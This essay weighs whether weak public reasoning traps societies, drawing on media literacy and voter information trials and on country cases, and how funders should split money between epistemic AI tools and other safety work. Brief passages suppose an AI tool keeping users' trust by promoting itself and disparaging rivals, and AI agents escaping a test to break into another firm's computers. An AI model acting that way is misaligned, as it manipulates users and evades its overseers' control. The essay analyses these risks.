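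Suppose a ministry wants to teach media literacy and borrows the curriculum of a country whose pupils judge news well. Within two years it publishes a syllabus, gives one teacher from each school a day's training, and makes the subject compulsory in 20,000 schools. The ministry can report all of this as progress even if its pupils are no better at judging news.

The syllabus requires pupils to compare today's news reports and argue about them. A teacher with 80 pupils, no internet connection and no experience of leading a discussion writes the definition of misinformation on the blackboard instead. Her pupils copy it down and pass the exam. The lesson also requires her to welcome doubt, including about what she says herself. After a few pupils challenge her, as some did in the Informed Health Choices trials, she may quietly drop the subject.

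Researchers who then compared the two countries would find that the curriculum worked in only one. They might conclude that pupils in the other country lacked the background to benefit, even though those pupils never had the course.

Pritchett and colleagues would have the ministry fit the task to what its schools can already do and judge the schools by their results. The ministry could begin with a few lessons on health claims in a hundred schools, send inspectors unannounced to check whether the lessons take place, and test pupils on claims they have not seen before. It would add schools only as the results held up. A donor could support this through "cash on delivery" aid, in which the donor and the government agree on a target, the government decides how to reach it, and the donor pays for progress that an outsider has verified. Pritchett and colleagues thought this kind of aid promising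 but untried. A media literacy test would need new questions every year, or schools would drill pupils on the old ones.

The success of Informed Health Choices in Uganda's primary schools suggests that weak schools can teach a course that suits them, at least when researchers write it and supply the books. It does not show whether a ministry would design such a course, print the books on time and keep checking the lessons, and the Kenyan results are not encouraging.

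### Telling voters about their politicians

Good delivery gets information to people, but they may do nothing with it. Elections are a convenient test of whether they act, because voters do not need an official's permission to vote against a politician who has done badly.

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on Metaketa I, a set of coordinated trials. The teams planned seven trials in six countries, but practical problems stopped the one in India, leaving two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The teams published their plan for analysing the combined data before they saw any of it, and promised to publish the results whatever they found.

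In the two months before an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters factual information about their current politicians, by flyer, text message or video. Voters in Benin learned how active their legislator was compared with other legislators. Voters in Brazil and Mexico learned about the misuse of municipal money, and voters in Burkina Faso learned about the quality of local services. One Ugandan trial covered politicians' policy positions and experience, and the other irregularities in local budgets. Most teams first asked people what they believed, to tell whether the information would be good or bad news to each voter.

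The combined data cover 24,007 observations. Good news raised the share of people voting for the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points. Bad news, which should have lowered that share, raised it by 0.4 points. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, and the information had no clear overall effect on turnout. The margin of error for bad news runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.5, so the trials do not rule out a loss that could decide a close election.

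Voters had plenty to learn, since their prior beliefs about their politicians were almost unrelated to how those politicians had performed (a correlation of 0.05). In some of the trials, people had trouble understanding the information. But the information did not detectably change how honest or hard-working people thought their politicians were, which Dunning and colleagues consider the most important finding. If so, the campaigns failed before anyone in power had to respond. Party and ethnic loyalty did not explain the result. Politicians in some places seem to have tried to undermine the bad news, but the information made no difference elsewhere either.

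The trials are therefore evidence against blaming institutions for everything, but they do not prove that voters in these countries are unable to learn. Fact-checks changed people's beliefs about as effectively in Nigeria as in Britain, but a fact-check concerns a single claim, whereas these campaigns expected people to revise their opinion of a politician because of one short message. That may be too much to expect of voters anywhere. In three of the trials, some people received the information in public and so knew their neighbours had heard it too. Good news had a large effect on these people, though that result comes mostly from one trial, and bad news still had no effect.

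### From information to action

In 2011, an East African programme called Uwezo sent volunteers to homes in rural Kenya to test children in reading and arithmetic. The volunteers told parents the results and suggested ways to improve their children's learning. In *Does Information Lead to More Active Citizenship?*, Lieberman, Posner and Tsai (2014) studied 550 households in 26 villages and found that parents who got this information were no more likely than others to help their children at home or to press for better schools.

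They respond by setting out what has to be true before information leads to action. In a shortened form, there are five links:

1. People understand the information.
2. It is new enough to change what they believe.
3. It concerns something they care about and see as their responsibility.
4. They know of something they can do about it, and are able to do it.
5. The authorities respond.

The last link in Lieberman and colleagues' list is the belief that officials will respond, because people who expect to be ignored will not bother to act. The list also includes a belief that neighbours will join in, if the action requires many people. But for the schools to improve, officials must actually respond, and officials in the Karnataka trial had no obligation to do so.

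As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each of the five links holds for 70% of people, and that whether one holds is independent of the others. The share of people for whom all five hold is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

So a programme that does fairly well at every step brings results for only about 17% of the people it was meant for. This figure assumes that the steps are independent, which is unlikely. If the same people always cleared every step, the share would be 70%, and if different people failed at each step, it could be zero.

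| Chance that each link holds | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|
| All five at 70% | 17% |
| One raised to 100%, four at 70% | 24% |
| All five at 90% | 59% |
| Four at 90%, official response at 10% | 7% |
| Four at 100%, official response at 10% | 10% |

The last two rows are like District C, where perfecting everything else hardly helps because officials so rarely respond. *Citizen-led assessments and their effects on parents’ behavior* (Carlitz and Lipovsek, 2021) accordingly recommends testing each link separately, tying assessment results to suggested actions, and directing the results to more engaged groups. Focusing on engaged groups would probably get more action for the money, but it could also miss the people who most need help. Nobody seems to have measured all five links in one epistemic programme, so how much of the limit lies with institutions remains a matter of judgment.

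Some information campaigns succeed. Lieberman and colleagues cite a newspaper campaign in Uganda that exposed how local officials handled school grants and had a strong effect on enrolment and test scores. They also cite a study which found that Indian state governments responded more vigorously to food shortages where more people read newspapers. An active press may therefore make governments more responsive as well as inform the public.

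Acting on better reasoning takes fewer steps in private decisions than in public ones. A pupil in Bihar who learns that exorcism does not cure snake bites can go to a clinic, if there is one, without persuading an official. Weak government response therefore limits the benefits of better reasoning much more for public problems than for family decisions.

Because the links multiply, a course on a public problem can raise understanding more in a weak society yet improve results more in a strong one. Suppose a course raises the share of people who understand an issue from 30% to 70% in a weak society, where each of the other four links holds half the time. In a strong society, where each of the other links holds 90% of the time, the same course raises understanding from 70% to 90%. The gain in understanding is twice as large in the weak society, but the share of people for whom the whole chain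 holds rises by only about 2.5 percentage points there, compared with 13 in the strong one. Whether the course is a substitute for capacity or a complement to it therefore depends on whether the researcher measures understanding or results.

The weak society could instead spend its money on getting officials to respond. If that raised the last link from 50% to 90% and nothing else changed, the share would rise by only 1.5 points, because so few people would have understood the issue. Doing both would raise it by 6 points, one and a half times the two separate gains combined.

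## Can a society with poor public reasoning improve it, or does the weakness sustain itself?

Improving the public's understanding and getting officials to respond both require good judgment. People have to distinguish a sound curriculum from a useless one, and an honest newspaper from one that takes bribes. A society whose members are bad at this may keep choosing badly and fail to improve. If so, a programme that succeeds in a trial could have no lasting effect on the country, while a much larger one might change it permanently.

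In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden suggests that poor public reasoning can sustain itself. He thinks people often choose to learn the truth when the choice is clear to them, but those who start out reasoning poorly enough cannot tell which methods lead to truth. Some make honest mistakes. Others prefer a particular answer, and the confusion lets them believe it while still thinking of themselves as truth-seekers. In a society that reasons well, people can recognise better methods, adopt them, and reason better still. Finnveden considers all of this plausible but not established.

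### What has to be true for a trap

The argument that weakness traps a society has five steps:

1. How well a society reasons depends largely on the methods and sources its people use.
2. People mostly choose the more truthful method when they can clearly see which one it is.
3. The worse people reason, the less clearly they can see it.
4. So a society that reasons badly tends to choose bad methods, which keep its reasoning bad.
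5. Nothing else improves its reasoning enough to make up for this.

The evidence that people choose truth when they can see it is mixed. Porter and Wood's fact-checks changed beliefs in every country they tested, but party loyalty interfered with the hour-long training in Bihar. Finnveden allows for this, since he thinks some people ignore all evidence, some find the truth even in confusing disputes, and most are in between.

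The best evidence that weak reasoners have trouble recognising good methods comes from *The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024), which asked 40,765 people in 21 countries to judge true and false claims on a simulated social media site. Participants judged 60% of the claims correctly, and those who felt confident in their ability did no better than those who didn't. Many people who need help therefore don't know it. But skilled people misjudged themselves too, so the survey doesn't show that weak reasoners are worse at judging their own ability.

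Another of their results fits the argument more closely. People who trusted news on social media a lot got 54% right, compared with 62% for those who trusted it little or not at all. People with poor judgment may be more likely to trust poor sources, or poor sources may worsen people's judgment. The argument holds only if both are true, and a survey taken at one time cannot establish either, because a lack of schooling might cause both the trust and the low scores.

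The argument for a trap depends most on its last step, for which there is hardly any evidence. A society that reasons badly might still improve slowly, just as a small savings account still grows even though it earns less interest than a large one. Finnveden claims only that poor abilities can reinforce themselves, which is compatible with slow improvement.

Several things could help a society with poor public reasoning improve. Some people who take a false cure notice that they are still ill. People can also copy a neighbour who is visibly doing better without understanding why the neighbour's methods work, and foreign organisations can bring in a course that has succeeded elsewhere.

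### How AI could strengthen the loop

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) extends the argument to AI. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Early assistants also shape what users expect, and so what companies can sell. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that a mediocre tool that wins people's trust early could keep it by recommending itself and criticising its rivals.

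Some forces work against these loops. Forethought points out that people stop guarding good institutions when things seem to be going well, which slows improvement. Anyone trying to mislead a society needs accomplices, and the more he distorts, the more opposition he provokes. When people lose trust in their sources, they look for new ways to check claims. Forethought expects AI to weaken these forces, because automated propaganda needs few accomplices and institutions adapt only at human speed. It therefore thinks public reasoning could well become much better or much worse than it has ever been.

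The forecast that a society's reasoning, good or bad, will reinforce itself has little historical support. Forethought cites the Scientific Revolution as a case of good reasoning doing so, and cults as a case of bad reasoning doing so. It chose these examples to illustrate the point, so they can't show how common such loops are. Cults also suggest that contact with outsiders might break a loop. They often make members live together and cut off doubting friends and relatives, which they would have little reason to do if outsiders had no effect. A whole country is much harder to isolate, though a government that controlled the country's AI assistants might come closer than governments have so far.

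### A model with a threshold

A small invented model makes the difference between a trap and slow growth easier to see. Let *c* be a society's capacity, from 0 to 1. In a society with a trap, *c* changes in each period by

c × (1 − c) × (c − 0.4)

Capacity falls when *c* is below 0.4 and rises when it is above 0.4, because the last factor changes sign there. In a society whose capacity grows slowly but has no such threshold, *c* changes by 0.1 × c × (1 − c), which is always positive. The table tracks a society that starts at 0.30 and gets no programme, a small programme that lifts *c* to 0.35, or a large one that lifts it to 0.45.

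| Capacity just after the programme | Trap: after 5 periods | Trap: after 10 | Slow growth: after 5 | Slow growth: after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no programme) | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 0.35 (small) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 0.45 (large) | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

If there is a trap, the small programme's gains are lost and capacity is back below 0.30 by the fourth period. The large programme is three times the size but has far more than three times the benefit, because the society then keeps improving by itself.

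Small programmes can still work if they follow one another quickly. Three boosts of 0.05 in successive periods bring the society to about 0.44, which is past the threshold. If four periods pass between boosts, each one starts from a lower level than the last, and the society never reaches the threshold. A funder who pays for a pilot, waits for the evaluation and then looks for new money may be leaving gaps that are too long.

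The model also shows why an ordinary trial cannot detect a trap. After five periods, the society with the small programme is at 0.27, while the same society without it would be at 0.16. A researcher comparing the two would find that the gain had lasted and doubled, although both were declining.

Nobody has measured such a threshold, and the figure of 0.4 is made up. A period could be a year or a generation. The model treats capacity as one number, although skills, institutions and delivery can change separately. Capacity can also fall almost to zero in the model, whereas Forethought argues that contact with reality and with other countries limits how distorted beliefs can become.

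### Finland and the rankings

Journalists and officials often cite Finland as a model of resistance to false information. Statista's *Media Literacy Is Not a Given in Europe* traces Finland's recent efforts to 2014, when the country, which has a long border with Russia, began preparing to counter Russian falsehoods after the annexation of Crimea. Finnish children now learn media literacy from kindergarten, and the government treats it as part of national defence.

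Finland was already strong before the drive began. In 2000, its 15-year-olds had the highest reading scores in the first round of PISA, the OECD's international tests. It also has a free press, little corruption and high trust in the news, according to the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Finland 2026*. The lessons may have helped, but Finland changed its curriculum nationwide, so there were no untaught pupils for comparison.

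The usual evidence for Finland's success is its place in Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026), which ranks 41 European countries. Finland came first in every edition from 2017 until 2026, when it came second by a fraction of a point. The index does not test anyone's media literacy. Its score is based 45% on schooling, 40% on press freedom, 10% on trust in other people and 5% on online political participation. Finland could cancel all its media literacy lessons and keep the same score unless reading or trust suffered. Open Society Institute – Sofia says that the index measures predictors of media literacy, but readers easily forget this. Bulgarian National Radio's *Bulgarians most susceptible to disinformation in the EU* concluded from Bulgaria's low rank that Bulgarians believe misinformation the most, although the index contains no data on what anyone believes.

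Direct tests rank countries somewhat differently from the index. Swissinfo reports that Finland, the United Kingdom and Norway did best in the Truth Quest survey, so Finns seem to be good at judging claims. But Switzerland, eighth in the index, came third from last, ahead of only Colombia and Brazil. Asking people how much false information they encounter is an even worse way to rank countries. The Lisbon Council's *Exposure to Misinformation (2022)* shows that about 70% of people in Finland had seen doubtful content online, twice the share in Greece, but this may be because Finns notice it more often.

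If the feedback argument is right, strong countries should pull away from weak ones, but changes in the index over time give mixed evidence of this. Between 2017 and 2021, the biggest improvements were in Estonia, Sweden and Ireland, which were already near the top, according to Education Estonia's *Finland, Denmark and Estonia top the Media Literacy Index 2021*. Between 2023 and 2026, however, Estonia and Sweden slipped a little, and Montenegro gained the most, rising from 32 points to 44. Only six of the 41 countries moved to a different group.

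None of this is much evidence on whether weak countries are trapped. Open Society Institute – Sofia rescales each component to compare countries with one another, so the scores don't show any rise or fall that all countries share, and they largely hide any widening of the gap between them. Ranks would stay stable if weak countries were stuck, but also if every country were improving at the same pace.

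### Taiwan after martial law

Taiwan, the other country people often cite, is not in the index. Its history is better evidence than Finland's because one part of its capacity was weak within living memory. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987. By then, the government had allowed no new newspapers for more than three decades, and the three television networks belonged to the government, the ruling party and the armed forces. Citizens had few places to check an official claim.

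Taiwan went from a captive press to a free and competitive one, and gained fact-checking organisations, in about thirty years. The government lifted martial law in July 1987 and the ban on new newspapers in January 1988. Taiwan first elected its president directly in 1996, and the opposition won the presidency in 2000. The education ministry published a policy on media literacy in 2002. In 2016, volunteers launched Cofacts, which answers questions about rumours on the messaging app LINE and came from the same community of volunteer programmers as the vTaiwan discussions. A professional fact-checking centre followed in 2018.

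That is strong evidence that a captive press need not stay captive, but weaker evidence that a society can improve its public reasoning when its other capacities are also weak. By 1987, about nine in ten Taiwanese adults could read, nine years of schooling had been compulsory since 1968, and the state ran schools and clinics well. Taiwan lacked free institutions, but it had the skills and administrative capacity to make use of them. A free press evidently does not fix schools, since the Philippines regained one in 1986, after the fall of Ferdinand Marcos, yet in 2018 its 15-year-olds had the lowest reading scores of any country in PISA.

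Taiwan also casts doubt on trust in the news as a measure of capacity. In recent Reuters Institute surveys, only about three in ten Taiwanese said they trusted most news. They may distrust it because they remember what it used to be, or because much of it is now sensational and partisan. Taiwan's example shows that a country can build fact-checking organisations without first restoring that trust.

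### How strong countries weaken

Hungary's decline suggests that strong public reasoning does not reliably sustain itself. The country was a member of the European Union with a free press when its government won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and rewrote the media laws. In 2018, owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation. Hungary fell from 23rd in Reporters Without Borders' world press freedom ranking in 2010 to below 60th by 2025.

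Schooling did not suffer the same damage. In the data behind the 2026 index, Hungarian pupils scored 473 in reading and Norwegian pupils 477, while Hungary scored 63 for press freedom and Norway 92. Hungary's good schools did not protect its press. Politicians who gained from a compliant press had the power to create one, so the decline does not look like the loop that Finnveden describes, in which people choose bad sources because they cannot recognise good ones. It is unknown how much worse Hungarians judge claims as a result, because nobody tested them before and after.

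Even Finland has lost ground in reading, the skill that matters most to its index score. Its pupils' average reading score fell from 546 in 2000 to 490 in 2022, although its schools were teaching more media literacy by then. Those lessons are unlikely to have caused the fall, but Finland's strong starting position did not prevent it.

### Did training in Ukraine last?

A study in Ukraine is one of the few to examine what remains of a short course after more than a year. Between October 2015 and March 2016, IREX, an American development organisation, ran a programme called Learn to Discern for about 15,000 people. Its 361 volunteer trainers taught colleagues and neighbours, usually for about half a day, how to spot emotional manipulation, check a source and find out who owns a television channel. *Winning the war on state-sponsored propaganda* (Murrock, Amulya and colleagues, 2018) compared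 207 participants with 205 others a year and a half later.

Everyone read two news stories and answered questions about them. One was a sound report of a shooting on the Russian border, and the other was a manipulative piece about minority languages in schools. The trained group scored 13% higher than the untrained group on the manipulative story and 28% higher on knowledge of the news industry. These are ratios of average scores, so if the untrained group had scored 50 out of 100 on the manipulative story, the trained group would have scored about 56. The trained group did no better on the sound story, and perhaps slightly worse. They may have learned to suspect everything, which would explain their results on both stories. Two stories are also too few to measure discernment well.

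The comparison also can't show that the course caused the differences. People chose to attend, and those who did may already have been more interested in the news. Murrock and colleagues matched the groups on age, sex, region and education, but only 21% of the former trainees who agreed to take the survey completed it, and these were probably the keenest. IREX was also evaluating its own programme. The gains may have lasted, whereas most of the benefit of the Ugandan parents' podcast had gone within a year, but only the podcast trial was randomised.

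At the start of the course, 60% of trainees said they cross-checked the news. Eighteen months later, only 32% of those in the follow-up said they had done so before the course. The researchers suggest that people had not understood what cross-checking involved until they were taught. If so, people can overrate their methods because they lack knowledge, as the feedback argument supposes, and a few hours of teaching can correct this. The trainees may also have exaggerated their progress.

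The 15,000 people were fewer than one in 2,500 Ukrainians. More importantly, IREX then began working with the education ministry to put the lessons into ordinary school subjects. By its own count, it had trained 3,612 teachers by the early part of the war that began in 2022. As part of the school programme, IREX also took Ukrainian officials and teachers to Finland to see how schools there do it, according to its *Learn to Discern in Education (L2D-Ed)*. UNDP's *76,000 Ukrainians take national media literacy test* reports that the number of people taking a voluntary online test rose more than fivefold in a year.

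None of these figures measures skill, but they show how a society can get around the problem that people with poor methods cannot recognise better ones. The Ukrainians only had to pick a country worth copying, rather than invent a good method themselves. However, foreign governments paid for much of this, and one sponsor, USAID, closed in 2025. It would be a better test of whether weak reasoning sustains itself to see if the lessons survive without such money than to rely on the follow-up survey.

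### Trap, slow growth or both

The evidence does not fit the idea that weak public reasoning traps a whole society. Pupils in Bihar and Uganda learned to judge claims despite weak schools, and Taiwan's press became free within a generation. Hungary's decline also counts against the simple model, in which a society above the threshold keeps improving unless something pushes it down. Taiwan and Hungary changed mostly because of politics, which the feedback argument leaves out.

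Some institutions may still be unable to improve. A ruling party that owns the television channels can use them to stay in power, and a ministry too weak to train teachers will struggle to reform itself. Power and money sustain these problems, as does people's judgment, so better reasoning alone may not solve them. Finnveden suggests that introducing a new method of finding the truth early may reduce resistance, because people may accept it more readily before they learn that it contradicts them. A government might agree to an independent fact-checking or forecasting body at first and regret it only later.

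The most reasonable reading is therefore that skills grow slowly, while weaknesses in some institutions sustain themselves. This reading is tentative because all these countries are famous for how they turned out, and few people study countries that failed quietly.

The best way to spend a limited budget depends on which of the two models is right. Suppose there are three societies at 0.30 and enough money to raise capacity by 0.15 in total. With slow growth, average capacity after ten periods is 0.59 whether the money goes to one society or is split between all three. With a threshold at 0.4, splitting the money leaves the average at 0.12, while spending it all in one society gives an average of 0.30, with nearly all the capacity in that society. Concentrating the money therefore looks safer, but if the threshold were at 0.5, even a society that received all of it would lose its gains. A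 trial could compare the two plans by giving some districts ten years of intensive work and a larger number of districts a less intensive version, then following all of them for several years after the money stops.

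## Should the limit change how much goes to epistemic work and how much to other AI safety work?

Someone who wants AI development to go safely can fund many things besides public reasoning. Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to detect when they don't. Policy researchers and campaigners work on laws, treaties and company rules. Even if efforts to improve public reasoning succeed only in capable societies, these alternatives may not be better investments. A new safety technique also needs capable people to adopt it, and the people who decide what happens with advanced AI have little in common with most of the people in the trials.

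### Mistakes that nobody wants to make

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argues that most of the risk that AI systems take control from humans comes from "unforced errors". Few powerful people want an AI takeover, but he thinks many underestimate the danger, so they may take risks they would refuse if they understood them. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about this risk, his probability of a takeover would more than halve. (People's beliefs are well calibrated if the things they consider 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.) He makes much the same argument about human extinction.

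This is one researcher's judgment of how much perfect success would be worth, not of how much any project could achieve. As an invented example, suppose the risk of a takeover is 20% and well-calibrated beliefs would reduce it to 10%. A project that moved people's beliefs a fiftieth of the way to good calibration would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points, if benefits rise in proportion. That would be an excellent return on a small budget, but Finnveden doesn't estimate how far a project could move beliefs, which baseline capacity would affect. The stakes also depend on the size of the risk. Someone who puts it at 1% would expect well-calibrated beliefs to lower it by less than one percentage point.

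Accurate beliefs may also change behaviour less than he expects. Suppose two companies both know that racing each other carries a 10% chance of disaster. If both slow down, the chance falls to 2%. If only one does, it falls to 9%, and that company loses its customers to the other. Both may keep racing even though neither is mistaken. They need a way to make an agreement and check that the other side keeps it. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025), an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, therefore recommends AI tools for coordination as well as for finding out what is true. An AI system might monitor compliance with an agreement, or let two governments check each other for dangerous weapons without revealing their other secrets.

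### An argument about power

*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026), by Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar, is about a different danger, in which a small group uses AI to gain control. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar argued that a gradual loss of people's ability to understand the world could be as dangerous as a military coup carried out with AI.

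She notes that control of information has historically played a large part in coups and in the decline of democracies, although the scholars she cites disagree about whether rulers usually attack free speech or the courts first. If everyone correctly understood their own interests, she argues, a leader would struggle to win a majority for dismantling democracy unless the majority really stood to gain. Courts and legislatures would also be more willing to resist, because they respond to public opinion.

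Hadshar lists four ways in which democracies decline. A strong party may capture the legislature, as in Hungary, or a populist president may override other institutions with the support of a popular majority, as in Venezuela. An informed public could deny both the votes they need. But an executive may also be powerful enough to ignore its unpopularity, or elites may collude against the public interest. Hadshar concedes that public understanding might not stop these last two. In her account, executives seize power where opposition parties and institutions are weak, and elites collude where state capacity is low. Her argument therefore works best where institutions are already fairly strong, which would make better public reasoning a complement to them.

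She also gives three practical reasons to favour this work. People can build the tools without waiting for a law. Some tools do a lot of good even if only a few important people use them. And the success of epistemic work is roughly uncorrelated with the success of other approaches. Many of those depend on governments or AI companies adopting good policies, and could fail together if the political climate turned against them.

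An example shows the value of that last property. Suppose a safety law and a set of epistemic tools each have a 30% chance of preventing a disaster. The chance that at least one works is 51% if their failures are independent, but only 30% if they always fail together. Hadshar is probably right that developers can build the tools in an unfavourable political climate. But the tools' effect depends more on politics than building them does, because a government that refuses to regulate AI can also ignore an unwelcome forecast or harass the journalists who use a new investigative tool.

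Hadshar wrote the note in half an hour and deliberately argued in favour, expecting others to argue against. A reader, Alfredo Parra, replied that he had stopped reading because she never defined an epistemic intervention. She answered that she meant the kind of AI tools in Forethought's design sketches. That definition narrows her claims considerably. A developer can release an app without legislation, but the course in Bihar needed a state agency to provide classrooms and find pupils, and a national version would need a ministry.

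### Why the tools might not help

Useful methods often spread slowly. Finnveden notes that most professions have never adopted the practice of assigning probabilities to important questions and tracking their accuracy, although he thinks it is useful. He guesses that it isn't useful enough for an outsider who does it to beat an experienced professional who doesn't, so professions face little pressure to change. He expects AI forecasting to be adopted more easily, because people who work on AI already measure its performance in numbers, and institutions will have strong reasons to use it once it is clearly better than their experts.

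The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives reasons to expect a longer wait. It distinguishes inventing an AI method from deciding to use it, and argues that organisations, laws and social norms may have to change before a disruptive technology spreads widely. It says AI has spread slowly in safety-critical areas. Slow adoption is a serious problem for a tool that most of the public or a whole civil service must use. It matters less for a forecasting tool that one adviser can use on her laptop, although her minister may still not act on the result.

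Qureshi partly accepts another objection, that companies will build these tools anyway. Banks will pay for forecasts that help them trade, but there is much less money in forecasting other things or in reasoning about ethics. She thinks getting a tool even a few months earlier could matter a great deal if AI is developing quickly. Society can also be slow to use what it knows how to make. Researchers had proven the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but COVID-19 vaccines based on it arrived only in late 2020. Finnveden advises avoiding projects that more computing power will soon make obsolete, or that industry already has good reasons to pursue.

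Work on epistemic tools could also make AI more dangerous. An AI system that forecasts well may plan well too, which would make it harder to control. Qureshi argues that a few small projects add little to the billions already going into AI, and suggests choosing safer tools, such as fact-checkers.

She also takes seriously the risk that a group with much better forecasts or negotiating tools than everyone else could use them to seize power. She replies that malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or a failure to coordinate. This is only partly reassuring, because seizing power may take just one small group, and the powerful get the best tools first by default. She therefore wants wide access to the tools. Finnveden similarly thinks that AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need access at about the same time, so that each can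 check the others.

The most fundamental objection is that AI may be especially bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, as the cryptographer Wei Dai has warned for years. Developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of data or on quick, easily obtained feedback. They can quickly test a computer program, but nobody can quickly check a 20-year plan for handling advanced AI. AI may therefore speed up mathematics, technology and the manipulation of people more than the fields that would help society cope with the results. Dai fears that it could even slow those fields down by producing plausible bad arguments faster than good ones. The finding that AI persuades people largely through the number of claims it makes, whether or not they are true, makes this fear more credible.

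Forecasting only partly answers Dai, because the questions in most forecasting tests resolve within months and so provide the feedback that strategy lacks. Finnveden suggests that researchers use forecasts of events one to twelve months away to learn which kinds of argument lead people to the truth, then rely on the same kinds for questions that take much longer to resolve. Nobody knows how well those kinds of argument would work on the longer-term questions.

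Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful, but still accepts that answers to philosophical questions generally can't be verified. Dai himself has suggested, more hopefully, that AI might eventually speed up strategy and philosophy more than science, because strategists and philosophers don't have to wait for laboratory results. He thinks good strategic advice would help a lot if nobody could pause AI development. But decision-makers might not think to ask for it, and might not trust it if they did.

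Trusting a tool that people can't test is also dangerous. Forethought warns that developers could unknowingly optimise a tool for the wrong goal, and that people could then make enormous decisions on its advice, such as handing over the future to digital minds that aren't conscious.

### Whose reasoning has to be good?

Much of the evidence on baseline capacity comes from schoolchildren, villagers and social media users. But a few companies and governments, mostly in countries with good schooling, make the most important decisions about advanced AI. A trial in rural Bihar can show that poor schooling does not prevent people from learning to judge health claims, but it provides little evidence about whether an executive in California will delay a product or a minister in London will accept a forecast that embarrasses her party.

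A survey of experts supports this division between those who decide and those who bear the risk. Peter Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarises a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. The 272 experts judged AI users and other affected people most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it most responsible for reducing the risks. If development continued as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. They defined catastrophe broadly, including financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths.

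Of the 211 of these experts who gave their region, 79% were in North America or Europe and only two were in Africa, according to the full study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only nine worked for a frontier AI company. The experts might have assigned responsibility differently if more of them had worked at such companies or lived in countries that import their AI.

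If a few people in rich countries matter most, lack of schooling rarely limits their reasoning. Party loyalty may do more harm, as it did among government supporters in Badrinathan's trial. Money may matter too, since an executive whose fortune depends on the next product has a reason to doubt that it is dangerous. And people who distrust an institution may dismiss its warnings, however well they can read them. These obstacles may not shrink as education rises. So although some attempts to teach media literacy in poor places have worked and others have failed, neither result is a reason for optimism or pessimism about AI policy.

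Hadshar's note distinguishes tools that need wide use from tools that need only a few users. The table's first two columns are based on her examples, and the others are based on how the tools would work.

| Who must use the tool | Examples | Capacity it depends on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the public | Tracing claims to their sources, highlighting rhetoric, scoring public figures' reliability | Reading, internet access, trust across political parties | People ignore it, or only one side trusts it |
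| A profession | Automated investigation of public records for journalists; claim-tracing for lawyers, economists and academics | A free press and officials who listen to experts | Professionals learn the truth but nobody acts on it |
| A handful of leaders | Forecasts, scenario planning, assistants that warn of decisions a leader may regret | Leaders' willingness to hear bad news | Leaders ignore it, or use it against everyone else |

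Tools for a handful of leaders largely avoid the limits of the public's skills, but their benefits depend heavily on the leaders' motives. Forethought suggests that elites might keep accurate information for themselves and leave everyone else confused. It also leaves open whether good outcomes require everyone to reason better or only the clearest thinkers. The answer probably depends on the danger. If a company would stop once it knew its model was unsafe, a few people need better information, but if it would continue anyway, a public, a court or a regulator must be able to stop it, and that depends on much wider understanding.

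Journalists, lawyers and economists may be the most promising users. There are few enough of them to train, and they work in enough different organisations that no single leader controls what they learn. They already know how to check a claim, so AI could save them a lot of time without teaching them a new skill. But they still need an audience, so helping them would achieve much less in a country where the government owns the press.

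### Agreeing on the facts but not on policy

Well-informed people can have the same information and still disagree on policy. Suppose that AI agents escape from a company's test and break into another firm's computers before the company notices and stops them. Independent investigators then publish a full account, which everybody accepts. Some company heads and politicians call for AI development to slow down, while others oppose any slowdown.

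Two people can agree on every fact about the attack and still disagree about a slowdown without either having reasoned badly. The one who wants a slowdown can point to the attack as a warning, and the other can answer that the company found and contained the problem, and that delay could also do harm by postponing medical advances or giving a less careful rival the lead. They may disagree about the future, or about how much risk is worth taking. The company heads on both sides would also have commercial interests.

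The investigators' account could still be useful, because the company might tighten its controls even if no law changed. But tools that only established the facts about such incidents would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

### An invented comparison with technical work

A rough calculation with invented numbers can show when baseline capacity should change how a funder divides a budget. Suppose the people who will make the crucial decisions about AI, and those who can hold them to account, could have low, middling or high capacity. A package of epistemic tools raises the chance of a good decision by 0.01 if their capacity is low, 0.15 if it is middling and 0.02 if it is high. With low capacity, people can't or won't use the tools, and with high capacity, they would probably have decided well anyway.

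| Capacity | Gain from the tools | Optimistic odds | Pessimistic odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Middling | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected gain | | 0.068 | 0.039 |

The expected gain is each possible gain multiplied by its probability, added together. Under the optimistic odds it is

0.4 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.068

Middling capacity contributes 0.06 of the expected gain under the optimistic odds, or almost nine-tenths. Under the pessimistic odds, the expected gain is 0.039. A technical investment that raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.05 regardless of the society's capacity would therefore rank below the tools under the optimistic odds and above them under the pessimistic ones. The ranking changes when the probability of middling capacity is about 27%.

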